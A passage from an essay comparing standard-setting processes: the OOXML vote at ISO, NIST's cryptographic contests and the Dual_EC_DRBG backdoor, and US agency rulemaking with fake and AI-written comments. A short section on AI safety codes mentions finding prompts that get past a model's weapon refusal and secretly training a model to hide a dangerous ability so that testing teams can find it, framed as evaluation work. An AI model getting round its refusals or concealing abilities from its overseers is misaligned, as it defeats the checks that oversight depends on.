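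The same eleven countries also became P-members of SC 34, the subcommittee for document formats, according to Updegrove's *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due*. ISO counted a ballot there only if at least half the P-members voted. Bryan (2007), who headed one of the subcommittee's working groups, wrote in *Report on WG1 activity for December 2007 Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1/SC34/WG1* that about two-thirds of the new members ignored their duty to vote. As a result, important ballots on unrelated standards failed, and his group had to hold them again.

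Suppose 12 members of a 20-member committee usually vote. If ten more join and only three of them vote, turnout is 15 out of 30, and one more absence would invalidate the ballot. Rick Jelliffe, who was in the Australian delegation, replied to Updegrove that many older members had also failed to vote. He blamed countries that cared only about the two document formats, regardless of which side they were on or when they had joined.

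### How new members reversed Sweden's position

A working group at the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) discussed the format for six months, and observers expected a no vote. In the two weeks before the decision, the number of voting members rose from 9 to 34, according to *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007). Twenty-three of the newcomers were Microsoft partners, and all of them voted yes. Of the original nine members, six voted no and three abstained. The other two newcomers are unaccounted for, though one may have been Google, which also joined late.

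Krantz, who listed the new members and their ties to Microsoft, put the membership fee at 17,000 kronor, or about $2,500. Seven new members would have been enough to outvote the six opponents, for about $17,500 in total.

The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that a Microsoft employee had emailed partners that the company expected them to join and vote yes, and had offered "market assistance" in return. According to Microsoft's *Open XML*, the employee wrote to only two partners and told them within hours to disregard the message, and Microsoft itself informed SIS. The company acknowledged that its Swedish staff had encouraged partners to join, but said that IBM had phoned many of the same firms to ask them to vote no. An SIS spokeswoman confirmed that both sides had joined late and that the rules allowed it.

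SIS annulled the vote for a different reason. The Register (2007) reported that SIS had evidence that one participant had voted more than once. There was no time to repeat the vote before the international ballot closed, so Sweden abstained. The format would still have failed with a yes from Sweden, because 18 votes against out of 70 is more than the limit of one quarter.

The double vote broke a rule, but recruiting firms to vote did not. A group that had studied the text for six months was about to reject it, and firms that had taken no part in that work could outvote the group in an afternoon. Under the IETF's rough consensus, those firms would have had to answer the six opponents' objections rather than just attend and vote.

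Microsoft had an advantage in this kind of recruitment, called packing a committee, because many local firms depended on its products and had reason to stay on good terms with it. IBM had business partners too, and Microsoft complained that Red Hat and others had joined the American committee only to vote no. The contest was therefore partly between two large companies' networks, and people who just wanted to open their old documents had no such network.

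SIS later changed its rules so that members had to take part in the work before they could vote. This stops last-minute recruitment, but a company can still sign up its allies a year ahead. Limiting the votes of affiliated members is harder, because the Swedish partners were separate businesses and some worked with both Microsoft and IBM. ISO left such rules to each country. The software executive Geir Isene argued in an open letter, quoted in EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures*, that this exposed the whole process to manipulation.

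### A study of corruption and the vote

Electronic Frontier Finland also tested whether more corrupt countries were more likely to approve the format in 2007. It divided 70 of the voting countries at the median score on an index of perceived corruption from Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. In the half perceived as more corrupt, 23 countries approved and 7 disapproved, compared with 13 and 11 in the other half. If corruption made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

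The group then included the remaining countries and switched to a test that uses each country's exact score, which lowered the probability to about 2%. Choosing a second test after seeing the first result makes a striking number easier to find. In a message forwarded by Rigamonti (2007), *OOXML vote and corruption*, the economist Allin Cottrell repeated both tests and found stronger evidence with a third method. But he used the same data, so he could not rule out other explanations. Countries that score badly on the index also tend to be poorer and may have fewer engineers to study a long specification. A body without its own experts may simply approve what an industry group submits.

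The pattern disappeared in 2008, as Electronic Frontier Finland itself reported. Most of the ten countries that voted no that year had poor corruption scores, among them Venezuela, Iran and Ecuador, while nearly all the countries with good scores approved or abstained. The 2007 result is therefore weak evidence about corruption, and it does not show whether anyone paid for a vote.

### Six thousand pages on the fast track

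The specification was more than 6,000 pages long, so reading it once during the five-month ballot required about 40 pages a day. The United States voted yes but complained in its comments that many key terms lacked definitions and that some passages referred to proprietary information, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

National bodies sent in 3,522 comments, many of them duplicates. Ecma grouped them and issued 1,027 responses on 14 January 2008, most of which proposed a change to the text. Six weeks later, more than a hundred delegates from 32 countries met in Geneva to decide on the responses. They had five days, which would have allowed a little over two minutes per response if they worked eight hours a day.

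Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS-29500 BRM Meeting* (2008) reports that delegates settled 189 responses in the meetings and describes all of them as deeply discussed. That is an exaggeration, because the same document records that delegates adopted a long list of editorial corrections together without discussing them individually. Updegrove's *What Just Happened?* (2008) counts 126 corrections in that batch. Therefore, only 63 responses, or 6% of all responses, received their own discussion and vote.

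The delegates decided the other 838 by paper ballot. They had agreed to this method by 29 votes to none, since the alternative was to leave the comments unanswered. Each delegation could vote on individual responses and choose a default for the rest. According to Updegrove's *Showdown in Geneva*, six chose to approve by default, four to disapprove and 18 to abstain, while four refused to register a position. Because abstentions didn't count, a few delegations could decide a change. The delegations approved 825 of the 838.

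Updegrove opposed the format, and his law firm represented OASIS, the consortium behind OpenDocument. He argued that only P-members should have voted, and their default votes split four to four. But delegates from several camps agreed with him that there was too little time. Tim Bray of Sun Microsystems, a member of the Canadian delegation, praised Microsoft's staff and said "a lot of good work was done", but considered the process broken. The Greek delegate Antonis Christofides wrote that his group had received only the 80 or so responses to its own comments and had just glanced through those.

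Microsoft answered that abstaining was normal for a country that had reviewed only its own issues, and that approving a change meant only that the text was better with it than without it. That defence is reasonable for individual changes but less convincing for hundreds of changes to one technical document, where a correction in one place can cause a contradiction elsewhere.

Frank Farance, who led the American delegation, said that nearly every response discussed at the meeting had needed editing. If the undiscussed responses were similar, the delegates approved hundreds of flawed corrections. But they had chosen the most contentious responses to discuss, so the rest probably needed less editing.

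### What the comments improved

The comments found real faults. Japan discovered that two widely used programs could not process the schemas, which software uses to check whether a document follows the format, and Ecma corrected the schemas. Malaysia pointed out that a rounding function treated negative numbers unusually, so the delegates added a version that followed common practice. They also approved new accessibility guidance and divided the text into four parts. As with TLS 1.3, outsiders were most useful on points that someone could test.

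The largest change split the format into a "strict" version for new documents and a "transitional" version that kept old features so existing files would still open. This made the standard clearer but had less effect in practice. Interoperable Europe's *Open source impeded by incompatibilities and inconsistencies in the Office Open XML* quotes Michael Meeks, a developer of the free office suite LibreOffice, as saying nobody uses only the strict version.

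Discussion didn't guarantee a good decision either. Thirty-three national bodies had asked for dates in ISO's standard format, and the delegates agreed after one of the liveliest debates of the week. Microsoft later reported that SC 34 was preparing a ballot to remove those dates from the transitional version, because some of the committee's experts feared they would cause compatibility problems between programs.

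Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval. ThomasNet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard* reports that the appeals did not win enough support on the technical boards of ISO and the IEC. ISO published the standard in November 2008, less than two years after Ecma submitted it.

### Who stayed to maintain the standard

Patrick Durusau, the editor of OpenDocument, made one of the better arguments for approval. He disliked parts of Microsoft's text, but thought that ISO approval would give governments and smaller firms a say in the next version, which Microsoft would otherwise write alone.

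Few of the subcommittee's 13 P-members took part in its working groups, according to its chair's *SC 34 Business Plan 2025* (Cave, 2025). Five national bodies sent delegates to its 2025 annual meeting. Of the eleven countries that upgraded to P-member status in 2007, only Lebanon was still a P-member. Ecma supplied the project editor, who had just completed the main work on the first major revision in ten years with a few experts. They had shortened the text and fixed the overwhelming majority of reported defects.

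## How cryptographic standards fared with and without outside review

Office Open XML became a standard because enough countries voted for it, but NIST, the US standards institute, chooses encryption methods through competitions with no vote. Anyone may submit a design or try to break one, and NIST's own staff decide which designs become standards. Outsiders influence the result mainly by attacking designs, and a working attack counts no matter how few people found it.

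NIST has also set cryptographic standards less openly. In 2006 it adopted a random number generator from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. Many cryptographers believe the NSA had rigged the generator.

### The post-quantum competition

A large quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. In December 2016 NIST called for replacements, and within a year it had 82 submissions, of which it accepted 69. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) describes how NIST put the designs online for anyone to examine, then narrowed them to 26 in January 2019 and 15 in July 2020. Of the four it chose in July 2022, Kyber lets two computers agree on a secret key, and the other three produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

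NIST published standards for three of the four in August 2024. In March 2025 it chose a fifth method, HQC, which relies on different mathematics from Kyber. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, explain that NIST wanted to prevent a single breakthrough from leaving it without a usable standard for agreeing on keys.

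An earlier NIST contest produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key.

| | AES | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|
| Call for designs | September 1997 | December 2016 |
| Designs in the first round | 15 | 69 |
| Winners announced | October 2000 | July 2022 |
| Standards published | November 2001 | August 2024 |
| Total time | 4 years 2 months | 7 years 8 months |

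The post-quantum contest had more designs to examine, needed two kinds of tool instead of one, and relied partly on newer mathematics. A year of the difference in duration came after NIST had picked the winners, while it wrote the standards and consulted on drafts. Neither contest was quick, and the post-quantum standards took longer than the average European standard, although nobody had to negotiate the text.

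### Rainbow: one researcher and a laptop

Rainbow, one of three finalists for digital signatures, dated from 2005. Its public key is a long list of quadratic equations, and only someone who knows a hidden structure in them can solve them easily. In February 2022, Ward Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* showed how to find that structure. His method guesses at random and checks whether the guess exposes part of the secret. Each check took 3 hours and 32 minutes on an ordinary laptop, and about one guess in 15 succeeds, so recovering a key took 53 hours on average.

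That was the smallest version of Rainbow from the second round. Its designers had enlarged it slightly since then, and Beullens estimated that breaking the newer version would take 256 times as much work. That is about a year and a half on the same laptop, or less if an attacker used several machines. The attack was still impractical against the larger versions, but NIST dropped Rainbow altogether that July.

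During the third round, Beullens had already found an attack that made the smallest version of Rainbow about a million times easier to break. But nobody could have carried out the attack, and Rainbow's designers replied that their design still met NIST's requirements. Recovering a key leaves no room for that kind of argument, because it doesn't rely on estimating a calculation too large to run.

### SIKE: two researchers and an hour

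SIKE was a method for two computers to agree on a key. It relied on a scheme that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011, according to slides by Castryck and Decru (2023), *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Each computer takes a secret walk through a very large network of elliptic curves, which are curves whose points can be added together, and sends the other computer the curve it reaches. It also sends the positions of a few extra points, which the other computer needs to complete the calculation.

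On 5 July 2022 NIST kept the encryption scheme SIKE for a fourth round of study. Twenty-five days later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven posted a paper showing how to recover a secret key from the extra points in SIKE's public keys. Their attack used a theorem from 1997. Their program broke the smallest version of SIKE in about 62 minutes on a single processor core and the largest in under 21 hours.

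Doge Protocol (2022), a pseudonymous member of NIST's public mailing list, reported the attack there the same day in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*. Jao, who had already seen the paper, replied 15 minutes later that the result was "legitimate, and very impressive". He mentioned a possible repair but warned that it might not work. Eleven days later, another member pointed to a two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired version too.

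Other people could check the attack. In slides dated 1 August, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, the mathematician Sutherland (2022) promised to demonstrate it by solving, in under five minutes, a puzzle for which Microsoft had offered $50,000. A week later, in *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, Pope (2022) published a version that ran on free software instead of the commercial program the original required. SIKE's designers acknowledged that the scheme was insecure and advised against using it.

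NIST's contest worked in that researchers broke SIKE before it could become a standard. But the underlying scheme had gone unbroken for eleven years, and more than four years of the contest had not exposed a flaw that two people could exploit with a theorem from the 1990s. Surviving public attack is some evidence that a design is secure, but how strong that evidence is depends on whether people with the relevant expertise have tried to break it.

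### Why people attack, and what attacks leave open

Olson's argument about collective action implies that few people will do unpaid work that benefits everyone. Cryptographers test each other's designs without pay partly because a successful attack earns them a reputation, and partly because many have their own designs in the contest. Beullens, who broke Rainbow, had helped design LUOV, a rival signature method that one of Rainbow's inventors, Jintai Ding, had already helped break. In the AES contest, members of rival teams found a flaw in Deutsche Telekom's entry while its designers were still presenting it. Self-interest benefited the public here because the only way to harm a competitor was to find a real fault.

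Microsoft could recruit business partners to vote for its document format. Its researchers also helped design SIKE, a cryptographic scheme that was later broken, and no number of partner votes could have made it secure.

Attacks could not settle every choice. Several key-agreement methods were still unbroken in 2022, and NIST had to weigh their speed, their size and its own confidence in their mathematics. One participant on the mailing list thought NIST had had three equally good finalists to choose from. After SIKE was broken, others asked NIST to invite new key-agreement designs. Participants had no say in the decision, but Dustin Moody of NIST replied within a week that the agency had no such plans because it expected the remaining candidates to be enough.

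NIST was reasonably well equipped to decide. Ray Perlner and Daniel Smith-Tone, who wrote its 2022 report with 12 others, had improved an earlier attack on Rainbow. Some participants still distrusted NIST. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer with designs in the contest, sued it in 2022 for records that included its dealings with the NSA, which had drawn suspicion before.

### A generator that its author could predict

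Encryption software needs numbers that nobody can guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA along with two constants, P and Q. NIST had invited public comments on a draft, but it had not held a contest and did not explain where Q came from.

At each step, the generator multiplies an internal secret number by Q to get its output and by P to get the secret for the next step. P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, where a computer can multiply quickly but has no practical way to divide.

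Ordinary numbers can show the danger if we pretend that nobody can divide. Suppose Q is 5, P is 35 and the generator's secret internal number is 12. The generator outputs 12 × 5 = 60 and keeps 12 × 35 = 420 as its next secret number. Someone who sees the 60 can't work back to the 12, but if they know that P is 7 times Q, they can multiply 60 by 7 to get 420. They can then calculate every number that follows.

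The real generator trims each output slightly, so an eavesdropper would have to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do quickly. Nobody can work out the multiplier from P and Q alone, but whoever chose the constants could have picked the multiplier first.

### Six years between the warning and the withdrawal

Some people saw the problem before NIST published the standard. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where Q came from. A colleague on the drafting committee answered that the NSA had rejected generating it openly, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. In January 2005 two employees of Certicom, an encryption company, applied for a patent that described how such constants could give someone a hidden key.

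The best-known warning came in August 2007, when Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the trapdoor in a short talk at CRYPTO, a leading cryptography conference. Their mathematics was sound, but NIST kept the generator in the standard for years.

One reason is that Shumow and Ferguson could prove only that a trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG was possible. To show that one existed, they would have needed the multiplier linking the generator's constants, which only the person who chose the constants could know. They said they weren't accusing NIST of planting a trapdoor. Without the multiplier, they could not recover a secret from the real generator, whereas Castryck and Decru later recovered one from SIKE. The standard let users generate their own constants, but products that needed government certification had to use the published ones.

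Many cryptographers also thought the matter unimportant, because the generator was so slow that they expected nobody to use it. But RSA Security had made it the default in a toolkit that other firms built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included this default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

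NIST changed course only after the *New York Times*, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported in September 2013 that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. That month, NIST advised people to stop using the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator, and in April 2014 it dropped the generator from a draft revision of the standard. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) treats the generator's backdoor as a fact. The circumstantial evidence is strong, though no outsider has produced the secret multiplier needed to use the backdoor.

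The trapdoor was dangerous even to people who trusted the NSA. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with its own Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that constant with another, which would have let them read traffic the firewalls were meant to protect. Juniper didn't disclose the change until December 2015.

At NIST's request, a panel of outside experts, including RSA co-inventor Ron Rivest and internet pioneer Vint Cerf, reviewed its methods. In July 2014 the panel recommended that NIST hire more in-house cryptographers and document openly how it developed each standard. The panel said NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. It also encouraged open competitions where suitable, and the post-quantum contest began two and a half years later.

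### Sound constants that nobody explained

The NSA had also supplied constants for a set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 and that now help secure much of the web. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, recalled when he offered a reward for discovering their origin that NIST had described these curves as "verifiably at random". To define each curve, the NSA started from a number called a seed, scrambled it with a public formula and used the result. Because of the scrambling, the NSA could not simply write down a curve it liked.

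But the NSA could have tried an enormous number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the agency gave the seeds "with no explanation or justification". One story held that an NSA employee had made them from a joke about deserving a raise.

In October 2026 Anthropic traced the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves to an ordinary random number generator started from the time on a computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own program to check this. If the generator starts from 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd seed it produces is the one for P-256, one of the most widely used of these curves.

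Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described an attack that would have required the NSA to choose from about 2⁷⁰ seeds. Valsorda calculated that someone free to pick any second in 1997 and 1998 would have had barely 2³⁰ (about a billion), a trillion times too few. The same procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why it left the others out, but Valsorda's estimate allows for them.

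The finding rules out the kind of rigging that people feared, though it doesn't prove that the curves have no weakness. Valsorda wrote that specialists had no serious concerns even before it, and that speculation had damaged confidence in sound cryptography. The NSA could have prevented most of that speculation in 2000 by publishing a few dates. After Dual_EC_DRBG, outsiders had good reason to suspect any constant that the agency would not explain, and because the process was closed, they could not tell which ones were rigged.

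### When AI models do the attacking

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using one of its AI models had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK among the nine designs in the third round of a follow-up contest. The attack recovers a key for a small version of HAWK in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic had released the code, so sceptics can run the attack themselves, as with SIKE.

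The same researchers sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still far too slow to complete, so other cryptographers have to verify it by checking the reasoning.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting a more serious discovery. Each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that already protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. NIST had held its contest to prepare for quantum computers, but the resulting standards were already available as replacements when these weaknesses were found.

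This is only modest evidence that open contests produce stronger standards. The companies did not name the affected methods, so outsiders can't tell whether they came from an open or closed process. If they include the older public-key methods that the new standards replace, then cryptographers missed these flaws despite attacking those methods in public for decades.

The companies are also keeping their methods secret, so most cryptographers can't verify the discovery as they verified the attack on SIKE. Secrecy is sensible here because a full account of a weakness in systems already in use would help criminals. Castryck and Decru could publish everything because almost nobody depended on SIKE yet. Public attacks on a standard are therefore safest before it comes into use.

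### Which parts of an AI safety code outsiders could attack

A successful attack persuades people because they can repeat it without trusting the attacker or counting the attacker's supporters. Others could likewise check the flaw that cryptographers found in TLS 1.3. By contrast, a company that calls a testing rule too burdensome, or a campaigner who calls it too weak, gives sceptics nothing they can test themselves.

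Some requirements of a safety code do allow this kind of check. Suppose a provider reports that its new model refuses to help anyone make a weapon. A researcher who finds a question that gets past the refusal can send it to the AI Office, which can try it on the same model. The model's answers vary, so the office might need to ask the question a hundred times and count the failures. It would also need the exact version the researcher used, which is why the test engineer's point in the earlier example matters.

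Outsiders could check tests of dangerous abilities in a similar way. If a provider reports that its model can complete two of the ten steps towards a dangerous virus, and an outsider gets it to complete four, the report is wrong. Hired intruders can likewise test a provider's protection against theft by trying to break in. A successful attempt proves a fault in either case, but SIKE's eleven years before it was broken suggest that failed attempts are only weak evidence that no fault exists.

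Outside reviewers have a harder time getting access to AI models than to cryptographic designs. NIST published every design in full, and Beullens needed nobody's permission to attack Rainbow. An AI provider keeps the inner workings of its model secret and can close a researcher's account. The EU code requires outside evaluation in most cases, but the provider looks for the evaluators itself, so people with the kind of unusual knowledge used to break SIKE might never be among them. Publishing a trick for getting weapon instructions out of a model in public use is also dangerous. Letting many outsiders test the model before its release would avoid some of that danger.

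Drafters could also hold a contest between testing methods. They might secretly train a model to have a dangerous ability that it normally hides, and ask competing teams to find it. A method that missed the ability would lose its place in the code, however many companies preferred it. NIST could easily discard broken designs because it had others to fall back on, and drafters with several methods could do the same. A regulator that discovers a bad test after the provider has spent heavily on the model will find it much harder to act.

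Much of a safety code can't be tested by trying to break it, as a cryptographic standard can. No experiment can refute a company's choice of how much risk is acceptable, its claim to have given its safety staff "appropriate resources", or its account of a healthy risk culture. Experts can criticise a company's report on its own risks, but the company can answer that it judges the evidence differently. Someone has to negotiate these parts or decide them. NIST decided badly on Dual_EC_DRBG partly because it relied on the expertise of an agency with its own interest in the outcome. A regulator that can't repeat a company's tests would depend on that company in much the same way.

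## Mass comments and negotiated rules in US agencies

For decades, US federal agencies have turned laws into binding rules on subjects from drawbridges to pesticides. In doing so, they have both negotiated and decided questions that no experiment can settle. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) counted 47,603 final rules between 1983 and 1996. With so many rules, researchers can compare how participation worked across them, which they can't do with a single code.

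### The duty to answer comments

US agencies usually make rules through a procedure called notice-and-comment. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule that responds to all the significant comments, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Nobody votes on the rule, but affected parties can sue, and judges can strike it down if the agency disregarded a serious comment.

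If a US agency had proposed the ten-day testing requirement from the earlier example, the engineer who spotted the missing model version could have explained the gap in a page. The agency would have had to address it or risk losing the rule in court. It would have had much less to answer if seven hundred company employees had written only that they wanted the requirement deleted.

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to match 42.3 million comments, which 44 agencies received between 2016 and 2026, with the text of the rules. When an agency modified a provision, about 11% of the comments on it had supplied wording that appeared in the final version. For provisions that the agency added, the figure was 26%. These percentages leave out comments on provisions that the agency kept unchanged or dropped, so a commenter's overall chance of success is lower.

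Heavily discussed provisions change more often, but the comments may not be the reason. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) examined 36 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), dividing each rule into single obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 52% of the others. But among obligations within the same rule, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance. Obligations with opponents changed about as often as those with supporters, and most revisions affected obligations that no commenter had mentioned.

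*When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy.

### Form letters at the EPA

Many comments are copies of a letter that an advocacy group or trade association wrote and its supporters submitted under their own names. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), by Steven Balla and colleagues, covers more than 1,000 such campaigns at the EPA between 2012 and 2016. *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns*, a summary by Prasad, one of the researchers, compares 720 campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations submitted themselves, often with technical or legal detail.

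| | Mass campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Share the EPA acknowledged | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of times the EPA cited them | 3 | 14 |
| Match between requested and actual changes | 26% | 42% |

The EPA did not ignore the campaigns, but the copies added little for it to consider. The average letter was 223 words, and if 10,000 people send the same 223-word letter, the agency has only those words to answer. By contrast, one consumer group's comment on power plant emissions ran to 16 pages of data and specific recommendations.

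The last row doesn't show that detail alone made the difference. Campaigns for regulation mostly asked for stricter rules, while regulated companies asked for lighter duties or later deadlines, which an agency may find easier to grant. Many letters also only expressed support or opposition. A campaign that supports a proposal succeeds when nothing changes, so counting changes is a poor measure of its success.

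Large numbers of comments can still be useful to an agency's leaders, even though agencies' decisions "are not exercises in vote counting", as Balla told E&E News in *Inside the oil industry's efforts to sway regulatory comment periods*. In 2015, EPA head Gina McCarthy cited public comments when she defended a water protection rule before a hostile Senate committee. About 87% of the comments supported the rule, and about 90% came from mass campaigns.

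### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

The most extreme case came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, Associated Press).

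Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, about 50 cents each. The firms it hired copied names and addresses they already held and claimed those people had agreed to take part. One of the firms used data stolen in a breach. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but three of the hired firms agreed to pay $4.4 million.

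On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality, and investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million. Forged comments therefore totalled roughly 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against.

Internal documents showed that the industry campaign was meant to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover". The FCC repealed the rules, but it had proposed to do so before the comments arrived, so the forgeries probably didn't cause the decision. The FCC cited individual comments by number in explaining its decision, and the political scientist Cassandra Handan-Nader recovered only about 1,200 links between those comments and the agency's responses. Microsoft's partners could reverse Sweden's position on a document format because each of them had a vote. Submitting fake comments gave no one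 a vote, but the flood of comments made it nearly impossible to learn what the public thought.

### Comments that AI writes and reads

The people who forged comments to the FCC relied on copied names and repetitive text, which software can detect, but a language model can give each letter its own wording. According to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that energy projects and environmental rules were attracting large volumes of comments, often written with automation and AI, and that some agencies were considering ways to screen them. H.R. 9643, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), provides for labels on mass comments and for policies on how agencies post and consider computer-generated ones.

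Screening out every comment a model helped to write would be a mistake, since a nurse or a farmer may use AI to express a point that is entirely their own. Under notice-and-comment, a comment's value depends on whether its point is sound.

AI could also change which points people make. Spangher and colleagues gave language models 558 proposed rules and asked what should change. Only 18–30% of the models' claims matched something a real commenter had said. When a model and a commenter addressed the same point, most models' claims agreed most often with comments from government bodies and least often with those from labour unions. For one model, GPT-5 mini, 5% of claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of people's claims. Asking the models to write as a union or an advocacy group did not close the gap. The tested models are well behind the best ones of December 2026, and a union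 that supplied its own evidence and demands would get a better letter. But if many people just ask a model what to say about a safety code, its drafters may see a lot of mild procedural advice and underestimate how many people object.

At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which uses a generative AI tool. Former officials warn that courts may overturn decisions made this way, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Software that groups thousands of comments by theme creates this risk because it may drop an objection that only one person raised, such as the test engineer's.

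### Do agencies favour business?

Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules, and that this influence grew with the business share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little evidence that business had an unfair advantage.

One explanation is what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain control by supplying large amounts of technical material that the agency must deal with. Spangher and colleagues' data fit part of this account. Industry concentrated 63% of its claims on costs and other economic effects, and law firms devoted 67% of theirs to legal questions. Agencies must address both subjects. Individuals spread their concerns much more widely.

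Comments on AI policy fit the theory less well. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did in comments of the same length. This is encouraging for anyone who wants drafters to hear from more than the companies, but the study counted citations and did not measure influence. A developer may also cite nothing and still give the regulator information that nobody else has, such as how its unreleased model behaves.

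Fan and Yao also found that, among heavily discussed obligations, comments from organisations were more dominant where the EPA only edited the wording than where it changed the substance. However, their "organisations" include campaign groups as well as companies, and they had to infer which commenters were organisations from the titles of the comments.

### Negotiating the text first

In negotiated rulemaking, affected groups help write the proposed rule instead of reacting to it. The agency forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. The committee meets in public and tries to agree on a text. Agreement must be unanimous unless the members unanimously accept a lower threshold. The agency usually adopts the result as its proposed rule and then opens it to comments like any other proposed rule.

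The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* traces the method to complaints that traditional procedures were complex and adversarial. Administrative law expert Philip Harter advocated it in 1982 and became the principal architect of the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, according to FindLaw's *What Next for Negotiated Rulemaking?*. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

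Coglianese tested both promises on the 35 negotiated rules that agencies had completed by the end of 1996. These rules took 835 days on average. The quickest, on Chicago's drawbridges, took 179 days, and the slowest, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, took nearly seven years. He compared negotiated rulemaking with ordinary rulemaking at the EPA, which had completed twelve of the 35.

| | Negotiated EPA rules | EPA rules generally |
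|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1,013 days | 1,108 days |
| Rules that opponents challenged in court | 6 of 12 (50%) | 26% of all rules; 35% of significant rules under two major laws |

An earlier study had estimated that negotiation saved eleven months, but it covered only four negotiated rules, which turned out to be unusually quick. With all twelve included, the saving was about three months. It would have disappeared if the EPA had finished its three pending negotiated rules at the end of 1996. Coglianese also started counting when the agency announced its plan to negotiate, which left out months of preparation.

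Supporters claimed that negotiation cut the share of EPA rules challenged in court from 80% to 20%. The 80% figure came from speeches by a former head of the agency, and Coglianese found no analysis behind it. Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If opponents challenged negotiated rules at the ordinary rate of 35%, six or more out of twelve would end up in court about one time in five. If the rate were the 20% that supporters claimed, that would happen only about one time in fifty.

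Some committee members sued even after reaching consensus. An asbestos industry group signed a limited agreement on asbestos in schools and then challenged the rule. In other cases, groups left out of the negotiations objected. Furniture makers, their suppliers and environmental groups agreed on a list of chemicals "of potential concern" that the industry was not using. Three chemical trade associations with no seat on the committee went to court over it.

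### Harter's reply

Harter called Coglianese's findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He argued that dates from the government's official journal made negotiation look slow, and pointed to cases in which an agency had published a proposal long before it decided to negotiate. Coglianese answered that he counted time only from the announcement of negotiations, so the earlier proposals did not affect his figures.

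Harter had a better point about a rule on leaks from chemical equipment, which was late because Congress had changed the law in the meantime. Coglianese accepted this but replied that new legislation delays ordinary rules too. Because the sample has only twelve rules, leaving that one out lowers the average for the EPA's negotiated rules from 1,013 days to 940.

Harter also objected that Coglianese paid too little attention to the differences between lawsuits. Some were minor. After negotiations over cleaner petrol, for instance, one refiner sued over the figure the EPA had assigned it, and the agency adjusted the figure. Others mattered more. In one, a court sent part of a rule on underground hazardous waste back to the EPA. Harter and Coglianese were still arguing in 2001.

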